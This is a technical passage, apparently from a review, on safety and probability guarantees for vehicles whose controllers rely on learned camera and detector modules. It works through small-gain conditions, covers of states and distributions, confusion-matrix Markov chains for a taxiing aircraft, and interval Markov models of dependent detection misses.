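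The penalty $L(K)\rho$ gives designers a reason to prefer controllers that respond less strongly to disturbances. Herceg and Antunes say that earlier PAC-Bayes work on robots also allowed for a shift but used the same constant penalty for every controller.

To calculate the bound, designers need values for $L(K)$ and $\sigma(K)$, and Herceg and Antunes derive them only for linear systems with known dynamics,

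$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k.$$

The controller calculates each action $u_k$ as a linear function of the states so far. The sequence of states and actions is then a known matrix times the vector $w$, which contains the initial state and all the disturbances. Weighting the states and actions by their importance turns this product into $M(K)w$, and the loss is its length. The constant $L(K)$ is the largest factor by which $M(K)$ can stretch a vector. The same matrix gives $\sigma(K)$ if the disturbances are normally distributed with a known covariance or never exceed a known size.

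The numerical example is a double integrator, in which the controller changes a velocity, which in turn changes a position. Each run lasts 10 steps and has 22 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The example uses $\rho$ = 0.08 and $\delta$ = 0.05 and shifts the mean of the disturbances by an amount within the radius. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, with $\rho$ = 0, was lower than the test cost for every amount of training data tested. The robust bound stayed above the test cost, and the controller chosen with it also performed better under the shift.

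The shift was substantial, since the whole disturbance vector typically has a length of about 0.094. Centring the ball on the nominal distribution also helps here, because with 22 coordinates a ball centred on the data would need about four million times as many samples to halve its radius. However, Herceg and Antunes chose the shift to satisfy the theorem's assumption, so the result doesn't show whether a radius of 0.08 would suit a real machine. They also estimated the averages over controllers from 24 random draws, and the theorem doesn't account for the error in those estimates.

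The theorem bounds the average risk over the posterior, so a single controller drawn from it may have a risk above the bound. The computable version also assumes that the controller receives the exact state, with no learned component in between. Treating a detector's errors as part of the disturbance would not solve this, because the theorem requires the disturbance distribution to be the same for every controller, and in closed loop the distribution of the detector's errors shifts with the controller.

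## Covering states and distributions with finitely many tests

The distribution of a detector's errors shifts with the controller, but if the image depends only on where the vehicle is, the detector makes the same error at a given place whichever controller brought the vehicle there. A limit on the error in every reachable state would therefore hold for every controller. Testers can visit only finitely many states, so they need an argument that extends the limit to the states they didn't visit.

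### From tested states to untested ones

A cover of a region is a finite set of test points such that every point of the region lies within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Suppose a camera module estimates the vehicle's position, and let $e(x)$ be the estimate minus the true position in state $x$. Suppose also that, within a distance $r$ of a test point $x_d$, the error differs from the error at $x_d$ by at most $S$ per unit of distance. Then

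$$|e(x)| \le |e(x_d)| + S\,|x - x_d|.$$

If $S = 0.5$ and the error at the test point is 0.05 metres, the error at a state 0.2 metres away is at most 0.15 metres. With a cover of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ metres, no error in the region exceeds the largest tested error by more than 0.05 metres.

$S$ is the slope of the error, not of the image or the estimate. A module that always places the vehicle 30 centimetres too far left has a large error but a slope of 0, so one test would reveal its error everywhere.

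If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, a region of radius $r$ is a cube of side $2r$, and each test point covers a cube of side $2\varepsilon$. With $d$ coordinates, $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ test points are enough to cover the region.

| Coordinates, $d$ | Test points if $r/\varepsilon$ = 10 | Test points if $r/\varepsilon$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
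| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 64,000,000 |

The number of tests depends on how many coordinates affect the image, not on how many pixels it has. On an unchanging street these coordinates may be only position and heading, but sun angle, rain and the position of each parked car add one each. Dean and colleagues, whose guarantee for camera-based control relies on this kind of cover, treat the image as a fixed function of the vehicle's state. They note that many of their results extend to noisy images if the noise changes the perception module's output by only a limited amount. Engineers can sometimes shrink the cover by describing the state with fewer coordinates, but they then have to treat the omitted ones as noise.

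### Staying near the test points

The inequality is useful only if the vehicle stays near the test points, which depends partly on the errors. Dean and colleagues assume known linear dynamics and a linear controller, and resolve this circularity by combining two limits.

Let $\delta$ be the vehicle's largest distance from the tested states during a run, $\bar e$ the largest perception error during the run, and $R_0$ the largest error at any test point. Closeness implies small error, by the inequality above:

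$$\bar e \le R_0 + S\delta.$$

Small error also implies closeness. Even with perfect perception, the vehicle would stray from the tested states by up to some distance $D$, because disturbances push it and because the planned path may not run exactly through them. Perception errors add to this deviation. In a linear loop the two effects simply add up, so

$$\delta \le D + G\bar e,$$

where the gain $G$ is the largest deviation that errors of size at most 1 can cause. Substituting each inequality into the other gives, if $SG$ is below 1,

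$$\bar e \le \frac{R_0 + SD}{1 - SG}, \qquad \delta \le \frac{D + GR_0}{1 - SG}.$$

The slope bound applies only within a distance $r$ of a test point, so the limit on $\delta$ must not exceed $r$. Rearranging this requirement gives the condition on the controller:

$$G \le \frac{1 - D/r}{S + R_0/r}.$$

Control engineers call this kind of requirement a small-gain condition. An extra deviation produces $S$ times as much extra error, which produces $G$ times as much extra deviation. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the deviation by $SG$, so $SG$ must be less than 1 for the deviation to shrink.

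Dean and colleagues' printed formula for the error limit has $D$ in the numerator, but their two inequalities give $SD$. This mistake makes the limit too large when $S$ is below 1, which is harmless, but too small when $S$ is above 1.

Take $S$ = 0.5, $R_0$ = 0.05, $r$ = 1 and $D$ = 0.3, with all distances in metres. The gain can then be at most 0.7/0.55, or about 1.27. For a controller with a gain of 1, the error is at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 metres and the deviation at most 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 metres. A gain of 1.5 would raise the limit on the deviation to 1.5 metres, which is outside the valid radius, so the calculation gives no guarantee even though $SG$ is only 0.75.

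The argument uses the slope bound to show that the vehicle stays where the slope bound applies. This isn't circular, because the state at each step depends only on earlier errors. If those errors were at most 0.4, the vehicle is now at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 metres from a tested state, so the next error is at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. By induction, the limits hold at every step if they hold at the start.

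This result also limits the collision risk under any distribution. If every tested state is more than 0.7 metres from the nearest obstacle, the vehicle can't collide in a run that meets the assumptions. The collision probability is therefore at most the probability that a run breaks an assumption, for instance because a gust is stronger than the engineers allowed for. The small-gain argument provides the error limit that the earlier sensitivity bound needed, one that holds in every state the vehicle visits.

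Designers can include the gain condition when they compute the controller, as Dean and colleagues do. For a vehicle that follows waypoints, $D$ grows with the distance between successive waypoints and with the controller's tracking error. A controller that reacts weakly to the camera has a low $G$ but follows the waypoints poorly, which raises $D$. The vehicle's physics limits how small designers can make $G$ and $D$ together, so a demanding route may require a more accurate camera module or more test points.

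### When the gain condition is necessary

Small-gain arguments have a reputation for excessive caution, since they assume that every error pushes in the worst direction. A one-dimensional example shows why this caution is sometimes justified. At each step, a vehicle corrects half of its estimated offset from the lane centre, so its true offset follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,(x_k + e_k).$$

A constant error of 1 metre eventually holds the vehicle 1 metre off centre, and no other sequence of errors of that size can push it further, so $G$ = 1. If the camera module always reports that the vehicle is centred, the error is $-x$, which has a slope of magnitude 1, and the vehicle never corrects its offset. The offset shrinks by 5% per step if the error is $-0.9x$ and grows by 5% per step if it is $-1.1x$. The boundary is therefore at $SG = 1$, which matches the condition when $D$ and $R_0$ are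 0.

Dean and colleagues prove more generally that, for any loop in which a constant error does the most damage, some error function with slope $1/G$ prevents the system from settling at its target. Their example is the double integrator with a standard optimal controller and an error proportional to the position.

The condition is necessary only when engineers know nothing about the error except its slope. In the lane example, an error of $2x$ has a slope of 2, but the offset still shrinks to zero because the vehicle overcorrects and halves it at each step. A loop that fails the condition may therefore work well, but the engineers would need to know the direction of the errors to prove it.

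### The experiments with cameras

Dean and colleagues tested the design in two simulated settings. One used 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and the other used 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images from the CARLA driving simulator. In both, the controller had to make a system with two position coordinates follow a repeating path, using only position estimates from the camera images.

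A linear function of the pixels was enough to locate the circle. The dashboard experiments compared a small neural network, trained on about 30,000 images, with a mapping method that matches each new image to one of about 200 reference images with known positions. For all three modules, the plot of test error against distance to the nearest training point was consistent with a local slope bound.

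They then compared controllers that satisfied the gain condition with two standard optimal designs, one for random noise and one for worst-case noise of limited size. The controllers that satisfied the condition kept the system within a bounded distance of the training data. The standard ones drove it away from the data, where perception failed and the control loop then failed too. The worst-case design assumed a fixed limit on the noise, so it didn't account for errors that grow as the system moves away from the data.

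The experiments support the mechanism better than the numerical guarantee. The reported tracking errors are medians and quartiles over 200 runs, whereas the theorem applies to every run. The simulated car also moved like a freely sliding mass with two independent coordinates, so the linear model was exact. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping method may not be smooth when it fails to match features. The runs using that method were safe, which suggests that the robust controller avoided such failures, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

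### Why samples alone cannot give the slope

Everything above depends on $S$, which the engineers don't know. Dean and colleagues estimate it by sampling states around each test point and taking the steepest slope they observe, $\hat S$. The true maximum slope is at least $\hat S$.

To see how much steeper, suppose that the samples form a cover with distance $\varepsilon$ and that the steepest slope occurs at least a distance $\tau$ from the test point. Some sample lies within $\varepsilon$ of the place where it occurs. If the error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between any two nearby states, the errors at those two places differ by at most $L\varepsilon$. Working this through gives

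$$S \le \hat S\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

With $\hat S$ = 0.4, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, $\tau$ = 0.5 and $L$ = 1, the slope is at most 0.54, and the gain in the earlier example can be up to 1.19. With $L$ = 5, the limit on the slope rises to 0.94 and the limit on the gain falls to 0.71, so the controller with a gain of 1 would no longer qualify, although the measurements are the same. The engineers have replaced one unknown slope, $S$, with another, $L$. Bounding $L$ is a stronger requirement because $L$ limits the slope between every pair of nearby states, while $S$ only limits slopes measured from a test point.

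Without an assumption like this, no finite sample limits the slope. For example, the camera module might be perfect except on a 2-centimetre stretch of road, where low sun reflects off a window and the estimate is wrong by a metre. Samples 10 centimetres apart can all miss that stretch, giving an observed slope of 0. The true slope, measured from a test point half a metre away, is 2. Resampling the same data doesn't help because the bootstrap, the standard resampling method, typically fails to give a consistent estimate of a maximum, as Dean and colleagues point out.

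Many learned components have no finite slope to estimate. For example, an obstacle detector's error jumps if it reports a pedestrian from one position and misses him from a millimetre away. The cover argument therefore suits modules that output a position or a distance, but fits yes-or-no detectors badly.

Random samples support a weaker claim that doesn't require smoothness. If 300 states drawn at random all satisfy a proposed error limit, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of states drawn in the same way violate it. This bound may not hold for the states a vehicle visits in operation, because a controller that steers to the same waypoint in every run can make a rare state common.

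### Smoothness of the scene instead of the error

Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, show that a perception error at a single point can make a control loop fail. In their example, the perception map is perfect throughout an interval except at one point, where it reports 0. Its average error over the interval is 0. But a sequence of targets can take an unstable system to that point, where the wrong estimate lets it reach the edge of the interval. From there on the map always reports 0, and the system's state diverges. If the targets were random, the system would almost never hit the bad point exactly, so the example concerns guarantees for every target rather than average risk. It still explains why Dean and Recht seek a bound on the error at each point.

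They estimate a position by averaging the recorded positions of similar training images. Let $z$ be the new image and let $\gamma$ be the largest difference at which a training image still counts as similar. For one fixed image, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\gamma L_h + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s}}\sqrt{\ln\frac{p^2\sqrt{s}}{\delta}}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of similar training images, weighted by similarity, $\sigma$ limits the noise in their recorded positions, and $p$ is the number of coordinates the camera sees. $L_h$ limits how far apart two positions can be per unit of difference between their images. The term $\gamma L_h$ allows for similar images taken from slightly different places, and the other term allows for noise, which averages out as $s$ grows. With $\sigma = 0.1$ metres, $p = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the noise term is 0.026 metres for 100 similar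 images and 0.113 metres for four.

The engineers can calculate everything in this formula from the training data except $L_h$, which Dean and Recht describe as difficult to measure. The smoothness assumption now concerns the scene instead of the module's error, so people can discuss it by looking at the street. It fails in a tunnel or beside a repetitive façade, where positions far apart produce nearly identical images.

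To cover a whole region, Dean and Recht use a simple but noisy position sensor during training, which lets the controller drive the system to randomly chosen points. With enough data, one error limit $\varepsilon_h$ then holds for every image in the region. Since the error no longer grows as the vehicle strays, the condition for staying inside a region of radius $r$ becomes $D + G\varepsilon_h \le r$. With $D = 0.3$ and $r = 1$, even a gain of $G = 5$ is acceptable if no error exceeds 0.14 metres.

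Dense coverage requires a lot of data. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the performance lost to imperfect perception shrinks as $T^{-1/(p+4)}$ for $T$ samples. Halving it takes about 64 times as many samples if the camera observes two coordinates, and 1,024 times as many if it observes six. Such coverage can be difficult to get even in simulation. In their driving example, the car collected data by driving in circles in one direction, which left much of the space of positions and headings without samples.

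### Nonlinear vehicles and planned tubes

Cars and drones are not linear systems. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, extend the argument to many nonlinear ones with contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories approach one another exponentially. They track two distances. One, $d_c$, is the distance between the vehicle and its plan. The other, $d_e$, is the distance between the estimated and true states. With suitable ways of measuring distance, the rates of change satisfy

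$$\dot d_c \le -\lambda_c d_c + g_c d_e + w_c, \qquad \dot d_e \le -\lambda_e d_e + g_e d_c + w_e.$$

The terms with $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_e$ describe how quickly the controller and the state estimator correct deviations. The constant $g_c$ describes how much a wrong estimate disturbs the controller, $g_e$ describes how much the error limit grows as the vehicle leaves its plan, and $w_c$ and $w_e$ contain everything else, including the perception error near the plan. Solving the two equations gives a tube around the plan that contains the vehicle. The tube stays bounded indefinitely if $(g_c/\lambda_c)(g_e/\lambda_e)$ is below 1, which is the small-gain condition again. A finite plan doesn't need to meet this condition, because the planner can calculate how wide the tube becomes by the end. The planner accepts a path only if the tube avoids every obstacle and stays inside the region where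 the data justify the constants.

Chou and colleagues offer three bounds on the perception error. The first is a constant for the whole region, which is the simplest, but a large error at one point raises it everywhere. The second is the error at the nearest data point plus the slope times the distance to that point. It is tighter close to the data but grows with the width of the tube. The third avoids that growth by taking the worst training error inside the tube and adding the slope times the radius of the largest gap in the data.

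In their car simulation, the image depended on three coordinates of the car and the positions of five obstacles, which makes eight dimensions. After 250,000 training images, the estimated radius of the largest gap was still 0.69, and halving it would take about 256 times as many images. The allowance for gaps was only 0.69 × 0.024, or about 0.017, almost entirely because the estimated slope of 0.024 was small rather than because the data were dense.

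Chou and colleagues define the largest gap as the largest ball without data that fits inside the region, which can also understate how far states near the edge are from the data. On an interval from 0 to 1 with one data point in the middle, that ball has a radius of 0.25, but the ends of the interval are 0.5 from the data. A safe calculation would use the largest distance from any state to its nearest data point, which is the $\varepsilon$ of a cover.

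They estimate the slope and the other constants with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in repeated samples. Each estimate is high enough with a chosen probability, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The car needed four such constants, and if each estimate independently has a 0.95 probability of being high enough, the probability that all four are high enough is 0.81. The extrapolation also assumes that the largest values follow a regular pattern, so it would miss the reflecting window if no sample came near it.

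In 150 simulated trials with the car, the vehicle and its estimates never left the tubes. The car left its tube in 90 of 150 trials when the planner could leave the region covered by data, and in 60 when the planner assumed perfect estimates. For a drone, the corresponding figures were 0, 61 and 142. In one crash, the plan left the training region, the perception error rose, the state estimate drifted and the controller followed it. These results are strong evidence that checking the region matters. The 150 car trials without a violation give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 2% on the violation rate under the simulated conditions. The planner also knew the obstacle positions, so the camera had to locate the car but not detect obstacles.

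### An error envelope fitted to data

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) replace the slope bound with an error limit that varies from state to state. They use a pretrained network to reduce each image to a few numbers and measure how far these numbers are from the values expected for the true state. They then fit a polynomial, called an envelope, that lies above nearly all the measured errors, with a penalty for those that exceed it. Their optimiser designs the path and the controller together. In a simulated car park, the planned path avoids a visually obscured area where the envelope is high.

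The envelope needs little data. Leeman and colleagues checked it at 500 random states. It contained the error in 91.4% of them when fitted to 50 points and in 99% when fitted to 500, with no further improvement at 1,500. Using a polynomial itself assumes smoothness, because a curve with few coefficients can't follow a narrow spike.

The theorem requires the error to stay within the envelope throughout the run, not just in 99% of states. If the error exceeded the envelope independently with probability 0.01 at each of 30 steps, it would do so at least once in about 26% of runs. The car broke a constraint in 12 of 750 simulated runs (1.6%), compared with 6.5% of runs for a controller designed as if perception were perfect. The theorem rules this out when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have been false in those 12 runs.

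As with the landing contract of Li and colleagues, 99% coverage isn't a 99% probability of safety. Leeman and colleagues also completed three runs on a real wheeled robot without a violation. With only three runs, the exact binomial upper limit on the failure rate is 63% at 95% confidence.

### Covering a family of distributions

Engineers can cover a family of distributions in the same way as a region of states. A single ball around the nominal distribution has to reach the farthest member of the family. Testing under several distributions, $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$, allows a small ball around each one instead. Suppose that every distribution $Q$ in the family $\mathcal{A}$ is within a total variation distance $\eta$ of at least one tested distribution. For any loss between 0 and 1,

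$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} E_Q[\ell] \le \max_i E_{Q_i}[\ell] + \eta.$$

The reason is the same as for a single total variation ball. Every $Q$ is within $\eta$ of some tested distribution, and moving at most $\eta$ of the probability can raise the expected value of such a loss by at most $\eta$.

Suppose the invented vehicle passes one parked car per run, and districts differ only in how far parked cars stick out past a painted line. Within a district, this distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and a mean anywhere between 0 and 1 metre. The engineers set up five courses with means of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 metres. Every district's mean is then within 0.1 metres of a tested one, so its distribution is within 0.08 of a tested distribution in total variation distance.

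They drive 400 runs on each course, and the worst course has 4 collisions. The 95% upper limit on its collision probability is 0.0227, as before, so the collision probability in any such district is at most about 0.10. If they had tested only the middle course, the distance to the farthest district would have been 0.38 and the bound about 0.41.

The engineers don't have to correct this limit for having tested five courses. The upper limit for the course with the highest true risk is too low with probability at most 5%, and the largest of the five limits is at least as high as that one. They did need a correction when choosing the best of ten planners, because they kept the lowest limit, which favours lucky results.

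If the family consists of mixtures of the tested distributions, the bound doesn't need the allowance of $\eta$. The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the risks of its parts, so it can't exceed the largest. Engineers who don't know how often it will rain should therefore test in constant rain and in constant dry weather rather than at many intermediate frequencies. More generally, the bound with the allowance of $\eta$ holds if every distribution in the family is within $\eta$ of some mixture of the tested ones, which can reduce the number of test courses considerably.

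Where mixtures don't help, the count grows as it did for states, but the exponent is now the number of quantities that distinguish one district from another. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 in the parked-car example takes 40 courses. A second quantity that needs the same resolution would bring the total to 1,600 courses, or 640,000 runs. (Covers of controller classes grow in the same way with the number of adjustable settings.)

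Long runs also weaken the bound. If each run passes ten parked cars, and their positions vary independently around the district's average, a difference of 0.1 metres in that average produces a total variation distance of about 0.25 between whole runs. The five courses would then give a bound of about 0.27.

A smooth loss avoids this growth. If moving all ten cars by a given distance changes the loss by at most 0.5 per metre, a difference of 0.1 metres adds at most 0.05 to the risk, however many cars there are. This is the earlier Wasserstein bound, applied around each tested course. The engineers then have to justify the 0.5, and the loss may change much faster for a vehicle that reacts to the parked cars.

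Recorded runs alone don't determine the allowance $\eta$, just as they don't determine the slope $S$. Two sets of recordings from the same street usually have no exact run in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1 even though the street hasn't changed. The figure of 0.08 came from assuming normal distributions with a known spread. If one district also has delivery vans that block half the lane, it may lie far from all five courses, and adding more courses along the same line would not bring any course closer to it.

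## Bounding a loop that acts on a classifier's output

A classifier's output jumps from one class to another, so a slope bound doesn't suit it. Engineers can instead measure how often the classifier reports each class in each situation, and use those rates to calculate how its errors affect the whole loop.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

For each true class, a confusion matrix gives the share of test examples that the classifier assigned to each class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) combines this matrix with a controller to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

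In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells, with a sidewalk beside cell 57. The sidewalk holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this doesn't change during the run. At each step the classifier reports one of the three, with these probabilities:

| Reported class | Pedestrian present | Object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
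| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller treats every classifier report as true. If the classifier reports "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan that stops the car in cell 56. If the report is "object", the car slows by one unit per step until its speed is 1. If the report is "nothing", the car accelerates by one unit, up to a maximum speed.

The chain assumes that what is on the sidewalk stays the same. For each position and speed of the car, the controller's response to each of the classifier's three possible reports determines the next state. The probability of a transition is the total probability of the reports that lead to it. With a pedestrian present, a car at speed 10 slows to 9 whether the classifier reports a pedestrian or an object, so this transition has probability 12/15. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes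 how likely the chain is to meet a formal requirement. Here, the car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop earlier.

A car that starts at speed 10 and needs 55 cells to stop has to slow down at each of ten steps. At the first nine steps, it slows down if the classifier reports either a pedestrian or an object, so mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm. At the tenth, the classifier must report a pedestrian. The probability of this sequence is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.0895. Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, which is a misplaced decimal point.

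Lower initial speeds made a correct stop more likely, because the car had more chances to recover from an error. Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of pedestrians it reports, against its precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Raising recall while lowering precision made the car stop more often for pedestrians, but also more often when no pedestrian was there. Maximising either measure made the car worse at meeting one of the requirements.

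The chain multiplies the probabilities of successive reports, so it assumes that the errors are independent from step to step. This is doubtful here because the scene never changes. If a classifier with the same confusion matrix made one judgement and repeated it at every step, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 0.67, instead of 0.09.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the same idea to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The study sorted the distances into five classes and the headings into three, and counted the errors in 11,108 images. These are the counts for heading:

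| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network outputs the correct heading class for 70% of the images and the correct distance class for 62%. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network outputs "left" 30% of the time and "right" only 2% of the time, so the controller often steers right unnecessarily.

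The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The published model code, run for three moves with the aircraft starting on the line and pointing along it, gives a probability of about 0.009 of breaking the distance limit and 0.017 of breaking the angle limit. Nearly all of the 0.009 comes from leaving the taxiway on the right, which could not be predicted from the two accuracy figures.

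Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject an image if the activity inside the network resembles its activity on images it had misjudged. The guard rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose to 76% for heading and 66% for distance. In the model, the probability of leaving the taxiway falls to about 0.004 and the probability of turning too far to about 0.008.

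After a rejection the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model treats these ten images as independent, so the probability of aborting at a given move is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it would probably cause the next nine too, and the probability of aborting could approach 0.179. The model also assumes that errors in distance and heading are independent, and that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images.

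### From estimates to intervals

Every probability in these chains is an estimate. The aircraft was far to the left of the line in only 398 images, and the network classified 101 of them correctly. That gives an estimate of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.30. In 2,101 images, the network never classified a left heading as "right", but the true rate of this error could still be 0.14%.

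Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for this uncertainty in the failure probability with a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the whole chain. The tool could not analyze more than three moves within two hours, even after they removed the transitions with zero counts. With fixed probabilities, analyzing 29 moves took less than a tenth of a second.

An interval Markov decision process is easier to compute with. It has states, actions and random transitions, and each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The worst case comes from an imagined adversary that chooses one distribution within the intervals for each state and action. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) explains that fixing the controller and the adversary leaves an ordinary Markov chain. The ambiguity set is therefore the family of chains the adversary can produce.

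For a fixed controller, let $V_k(s)$ be the largest probability of a collision by the end of the run if the vehicle is in state $s$ at step $k$. At the last step, $V$ is 1 in collision states and 0 elsewhere. The calculation then works backwards. In a collision state, $V_k(s)$ stays at 1, and in any other state

$$V_k(s) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_{k+1}(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s)$ contains every distribution over next states that respects the intervals. If the engineers still have to choose the controller, they compute this maximum for each action and take the action with the smallest one.

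Finding the maximum requires only sorting, by a method that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a tutorial, sets out. Give every next state its lower limit. Then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and moving to the next one whenever a state reaches its upper limit. Suppose there are three next states:

| Next state | Later collision probability | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
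|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coasting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Braking | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 of the probability to assign. Accelerating gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper limit, and coasting gets the other 0.10. The collision probability is then 0.152, compared with 0.094 under the estimates. The worst distribution depends only on the order of the next states' values, not on how much they differ. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this property to prove that such problems can be solved efficiently.

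The bound can be computed backwards one state at a time because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) calls this the rectangular property. This property can make the bound loose. Suppose a run is safe exactly when a classifier outputs "clear" at the first step and "blocked" at the second, and the probability of "clear" is unknown but constant, between 0.4 and 0.6. The run is then safe with probability at least 0.24. An adversary that can change the probability between steps can reduce this to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 by choosing 0.4 for the first step and 0.6 for the second. The bound is still valid because the adversary's options include keeping the probability constant.

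### Three misses in a row

The intervals account for uncertain rates, but they don't by themselves account for dependence between errors. Take three consecutive frames, in each of which the detector misses the obstacle with probability 0.1, and suppose the vehicle collides if it misses all three. The worst-case collision probability depends on what else the engineers know:

| Knowledge about the misses | Largest probability of three misses |
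|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.001 |
| After any miss, the next frame is a miss at most 32% of the time | 0.010 |
| The same limit, but only for the second frame | 0.032 |
| Nothing beyond the 10% rate | 0.1 |

The last row is the limit that the single-frame rate gave earlier. A detector that misses either all three frames or none reaches it.

The second row comes from a backward recursion whose state is the number of misses so far. After two misses, the worst-case collision probability is 0.32. After one miss, it is 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.102. At the start, it is 0.1 × 0.102, or about 0.01. The 0.32 limit has to hold after the second miss as well as the first. If the testers counted only pairs of frames, the third frame could repeat the second every time, and the best bound they could claim would be 0.032.

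Suppose the engineers ignore dependence but allow for sampling error, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.12 for the miss rate in every frame. The adversary picks 0.12 each time, so the bound is 0.12³, or 0.0017, which is far below 0.1 and even below 0.01. The interval covers an error in the average rate but not the much higher rate that may follow a miss. To cover dependent errors, an interval has to contain the probability of a miss after every possible history.

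Dependence between misses can matter more than a tenfold improvement in accuracy. A detector that misses 1% of frames, but always misses all three together, causes a collision with probability 0.01. A detector that misses 10% of frames independently causes a collision with probability 0.001. If the engineers know nothing about the dependence, they need a miss rate of at most 0.1% to guarantee a collision probability no higher than 0.001.

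The effect persists over a full run of 50 frames. Suppose the average miss rate stays at 10%, but the rate is 32% after a miss and 7.6% after a detection. The collision probability is then about 0.29, compared with 0.0425 for independent misses. The testers can estimate the 32% from the recordings they already have by counting how often another miss follows a miss. As before, they should base the confidence interval for this rate on whole runs rather than single frames.

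### A conservative model of a detector

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give a proof for an interval model built from data. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its detector reports one. The probability of detection depends on distance, which varies continuously, while the model needs a finite number of states. They build it in three steps:

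1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, compute an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the detection rate. For an overall error probability of $\alpha$ and $m$ bins, each interval may fail with probability $\alpha/m$.
3. Fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to detection against distance. Widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

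The third step is necessary because the data in a bin determine only its average detection rate. If the rate changes by at most $\delta$ across the bin, the rate at every point is within $\delta$ of the average, so widening the interval by $\delta$ on each side covers all of these rates.

The rest of the proof adds up the intervals' error probabilities to show that all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A separate model of the car and its controller contains every next state that can follow a detection or a miss. Combining this model with the intervals gives an interval Markov decision process that contains the true probabilities of the next state, wherever the car is. Its lowest safety probability is therefore no higher than the true safety probability.

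The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues do not prove this assumption, but report that it largely held in their case studies. A detector that fails only within a narrow range of distances would violate it, because a logistic curve, like the polynomial envelope described earlier, cannot follow a sudden change.

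Bin width involves a trade-off because wider bins require more widening of the interval but contain more frames. In one experiment, the probability of detection followed a known curve that falls from nearly 1 close to the obstacle to 0.5 at 35 metres. With about 860 frames per metre over 50 metres, and 95% confidence overall, 5-metre bins would give an interval near the steepest point that extends about 0.15 either side of the average, mostly because of the widening. The interval would extend about 0.13 either side with 25-centimetre bins, mostly because each contains so few frames, and about 0.08 with 1-metre bins.

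A second experiment used the YOLO11 detector in the CARLA driving simulator. To build the model, Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 frames in 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then let the car brake for itself in 500 runs that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the crash probability.

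The full model's range of safety probabilities contained the measured interval at every bin width. Without the widening, it did so only for small bins, and a model with point estimates instead of confidence intervals never did. The data came from much slower driving than the test, so the result also gives some support to reusing each state's error rates with a different controller.

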